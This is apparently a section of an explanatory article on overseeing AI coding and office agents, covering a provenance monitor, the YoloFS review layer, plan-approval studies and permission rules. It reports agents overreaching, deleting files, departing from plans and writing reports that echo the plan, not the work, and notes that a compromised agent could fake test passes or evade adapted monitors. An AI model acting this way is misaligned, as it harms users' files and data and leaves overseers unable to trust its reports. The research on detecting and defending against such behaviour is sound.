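As a precaution, a file's ancestry includes an input even if the agent copied nothing from that input, so sensitive data can't disappear from the record when the agent copies or renames a file.

But a legitimate file of totals also descends from the raw rows, because the agent has to read the rows to add them up. Ancestry alone would flag both versions of report.csv. The monitor therefore also has to consider what the agent did with the rows, such as selecting or summing them, when it compares the file with the restriction. It then gives one of three verdicts:

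```text
unknown      the record needed to judge the action is incomplete
violation    the action's effect would break a restriction
allowed      otherwise
```

The monitor checks for missing evidence first. If it has no record of how the agent made report.csv, it can't return "allowed" just because it found nothing wrong.

In a test with 120 scripted violations, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alerts on 120 harmless requests and returned "unknown" for two. It detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. Hossain and colleagues also removed parts of the monitor and made its task harder:

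| Version or test | Cumulative violations detected, of 80 | False alerts, of 120 | Attacked runs with a harmful effect, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete monitor | 69 | 5 | 6 |
| Without links between files | 48 | 6 | 18 |
| Without a record of earlier steps | 16 | 3 | 31 |
| Without the user's restrictions | 30 | 15 | 27 |
| Attacks adapted to the monitor | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| Incomplete records | 51 | 8 | 8 |

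The last column shows the results when software blocked every action with a verdict of "violation" or "unknown". Without any blocking, the same agent caused harm in 52 of the 120 runs. Without the user's restrictions, the monitor could only give general warnings about sensitive actions, so it missed most cumulative violations and raised three times as many false alerts.

Blocking also stopped some legitimate work. With complete records, it lowered the agent's completion rate on 120 harmless tasks from 86.7% to 83.3%. With incomplete records, the rate fell to 76.7% because the software blocked so many unknown cases. The researchers suggest sending these cases to a person and stating what is missing. A reviewer who read "No record of how the agent made report.csv" could open the file to check it. The tests used two small open models, so the number of harmful actions might differ considerably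 with a current commercial agent.

### Commands that don't reveal their effects

A monitor can trace files only if it can determine what each command does to them, and the text of a command is an unreliable indicator of its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and the rest described weaknesses that had not yet caused known damage.

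Uninformative approval requests were part of the problem in 31 reports. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In another case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". Unless it is quoted or escaped, that character stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead. A reviewer who compared the target on the card with the name of the unwanted file would have seen that they matched.

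Software that checks commands by their text has the same problem. It can block "rm", the usual command for deleting files, but an agent can still delete them with a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues found this kind of failure in 52 reports.

Among reports that said whether the user could recover the files, 40% described at least some permanent loss. In 68% of cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. People are more likely to publish reports of disasters than of small mistakes, so these percentages probably overstate how serious the typical error is.

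The researchers' remedy, YoloFS, shows the reviewer what happened to the files. Like Caper, described earlier, it lets a command run before anyone accepts its results. YoloFS keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files throughout a session, and the user reviews them before making them permanent. For a deployment script, the reviewer might see this:

```text
Command    ./deploy.sh

Created    staging/   (copy of src/)
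Deleted    src/
```

The second line shows that the script deletes the original source code, which a reviewer wouldn't guess from the script's name. These changes were recorded, not predicted by a language model.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. After each command, the agent saw a list of changed files. In eight tasks, it recognised the damage and restored the earlier state by itself. In the other three, including a deployment script like this one, it noticed the changes but considered them normal. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes.

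The test had no users, so it doesn't show how many would have done so. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. A real session can change hundreds of files, and a deletion would be easy to miss in the middle of a list that long. The display should put deletions of existing work first and group the rest.

YoloFS can't undo a leak, so it asks the user before a program reads a sensitive file, and the request names the file, not just the command. If "cargo build", a routine command for building software, tried to read the user's login key, the user would see a request about that key. On 112 routine file tasks, this better information didn't require more interruptions. Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user decisions with YoloFS and 0.9 without it.

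### Approving the plan

A reviewer can also judge the whole task before the agent starts. A plan shows how the steps fit together, and people seem more willing to object to a plan than to a single prompt, as the refusal rates from Anthropic suggested. For the auditor, the plan might be to reconcile the invoices, write the totals to report.csv and send it, exactly as the user wanted. But the agent reads the hidden instructions only later, so the reviewer could not learn of them from the plan.

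Agents also depart from their plans without any attack. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents write a plan and then carry it out step by step. The share of runs that completed all the checkable steps in order ranged from 12% to 68%, depending on the model and the kind of task. Agents followed longer plans less often. On a web-browsing benchmark, one model kept to 31.5% of its plans with four or five steps but only 8.6% of those with eight to ten. The measure is strict, because it counts a harmless change of order as a failure, but the results suggest that a reviewer who approves a ten-step plan learns little about which steps the agent will run.

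Reminding an agent of its plan helps somewhat. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent and found that repeating the plan every five steps reduced departures from it and improved results. But the agent could still ignore the plan, because no software enforced it.

Even an agent that follows a good plan can fill in the wrong values. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Of the 717 attempts with a plan of the highest quality, 235 still ended with the wrong result. In 48.9% of these failures, the agent chose the right actions but gave at least one of them a wrong value. Similarly, the step "Pay Harlow Print's invoice" would be correct whichever account the agent used, so approving the plan doesn't replace checking the account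 number when the payment is about to go out.

People aren't especially good at judging plans either. In the same study, many participants trusted flawed plans because they seemed plausible. Participants who could edit plans also tended to make the best ones slightly worse.

For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners and heard similar accounts of hurried approval. Six skimmed plans, limited their time on them or skipped them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. The researchers then built a tool, also called Waypoint, that separates what the agent has confirmed from what it is assuming, collapses technical detail and attaches a test to each stage where possible.

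Sixteen developers each planned one software feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, they made 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with 6 in plan mode, and 15 corrections to what the software should do, compared with 7. Reviewing and revising the plan, including the time the agent spent on revisions, took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with plan mode.

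Agents then carried out all the accepted plans. They followed 31 of the 33 checkable requests that developers had added with Waypoint, but only 11 of 18 with the ordinary mode. Waypoint also gives the agent extra instructions while it works, which may explain much of this difference. Most of the ignored requests concerned tests and final checks. Felder and colleagues didn't plant errors in the plans, so the experiment can't show whether Waypoint helps people find more errors. Developers were more willing to let the agent proceed with a Waypoint plan, but didn't score significantly better on a quiz about the plan and the code.

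The tests are the most useful part for a case like report.csv. If the approved plan includes the condition "report.csv contains one total per supplier and no invoice rows", ordinary code can check the file just before the agent sends it. In Waypoint, the agent runs the tests and records the results, so a compromised agent could report a false pass. Trusted code should check any restriction that matters.

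Reading the agent's final report is a poor substitute. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' reports with the recorded actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, which isn't dishonest in itself, since a summary ought to be short. But the further an agent's actions departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. A reviewer who compares the report with the plan may therefore be falsely reassured when the agent has not followed the plan.

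Some systems ask for approval even earlier, through standing rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve each action individually. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

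The people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but the conditions differed in several ways, so Yan can't isolate the cause. A "never" rule for sending invoice rows outside the company would protect the user better than another request to approve.

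### When the summary is wrong

Reviewers may believe the ledger's effect line when it is wrong. Every effect line in the experiment with volunteers was correct, so the experiment did not test this. In practice, the monitor might miss that report.csv contains raw rows and describe it as a file of totals. The card would then present a harmful action as what the user had asked for.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, and volunteers with the ledger approved 22 of 80. Suppose that reviewers approve the same share when the monitor is right, and approve every violation that it fails to detect:

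```text
monitor detects it         69/80 × 22/80  =  23.7%
monitor doesn't detect it  11/80 × 100%   =  13.8%
total approved                            =  37.5%

approved with the log      29/80          =  36.3%
```

The ledger loses its advantage over the log unless reviewers still refuse about 9% or more of the violations that the monitor missed. This estimate combines two different sets of cases, and it is somewhat pessimistic because it treats "unknown" verdicts as false reassurance from the card. But misplaced confidence is a real danger. With the redesigned summary that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, people missed as many wrong answers as before and felt surer about the ones they missed.

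If software automatically blocks every violation it detects, the harmful requests that still reach a person are the ones it has misjudged, and their effect lines will usually look harmless. The effect line is then most useful when the verdict is "unknown" or when the user wants to make an exception to the original restriction.

Hossain and colleagues recognise the problem. They recommend linking every statement to the recorded steps behind it and showing missing evidence as missing, and they call for an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries. Links help only if reviewers open them, though, and a link to a faulty record may simply repeat the mistake. For a file, the card can also show part of the contents:

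```text
report.csv    412 rows

invoice_id    supplier        amount
HP-2291       Harlow Print    18,400.00
HP-2304       Harlow Print    11,950.00
...
```

A reviewer who expected one total per supplier can see the problem here even if the monitor can no longer trace the file's source. An attacker could put genuine totals in the first few lines and the invoice rows below them, so the preview should include the row count and a few rows from further down.
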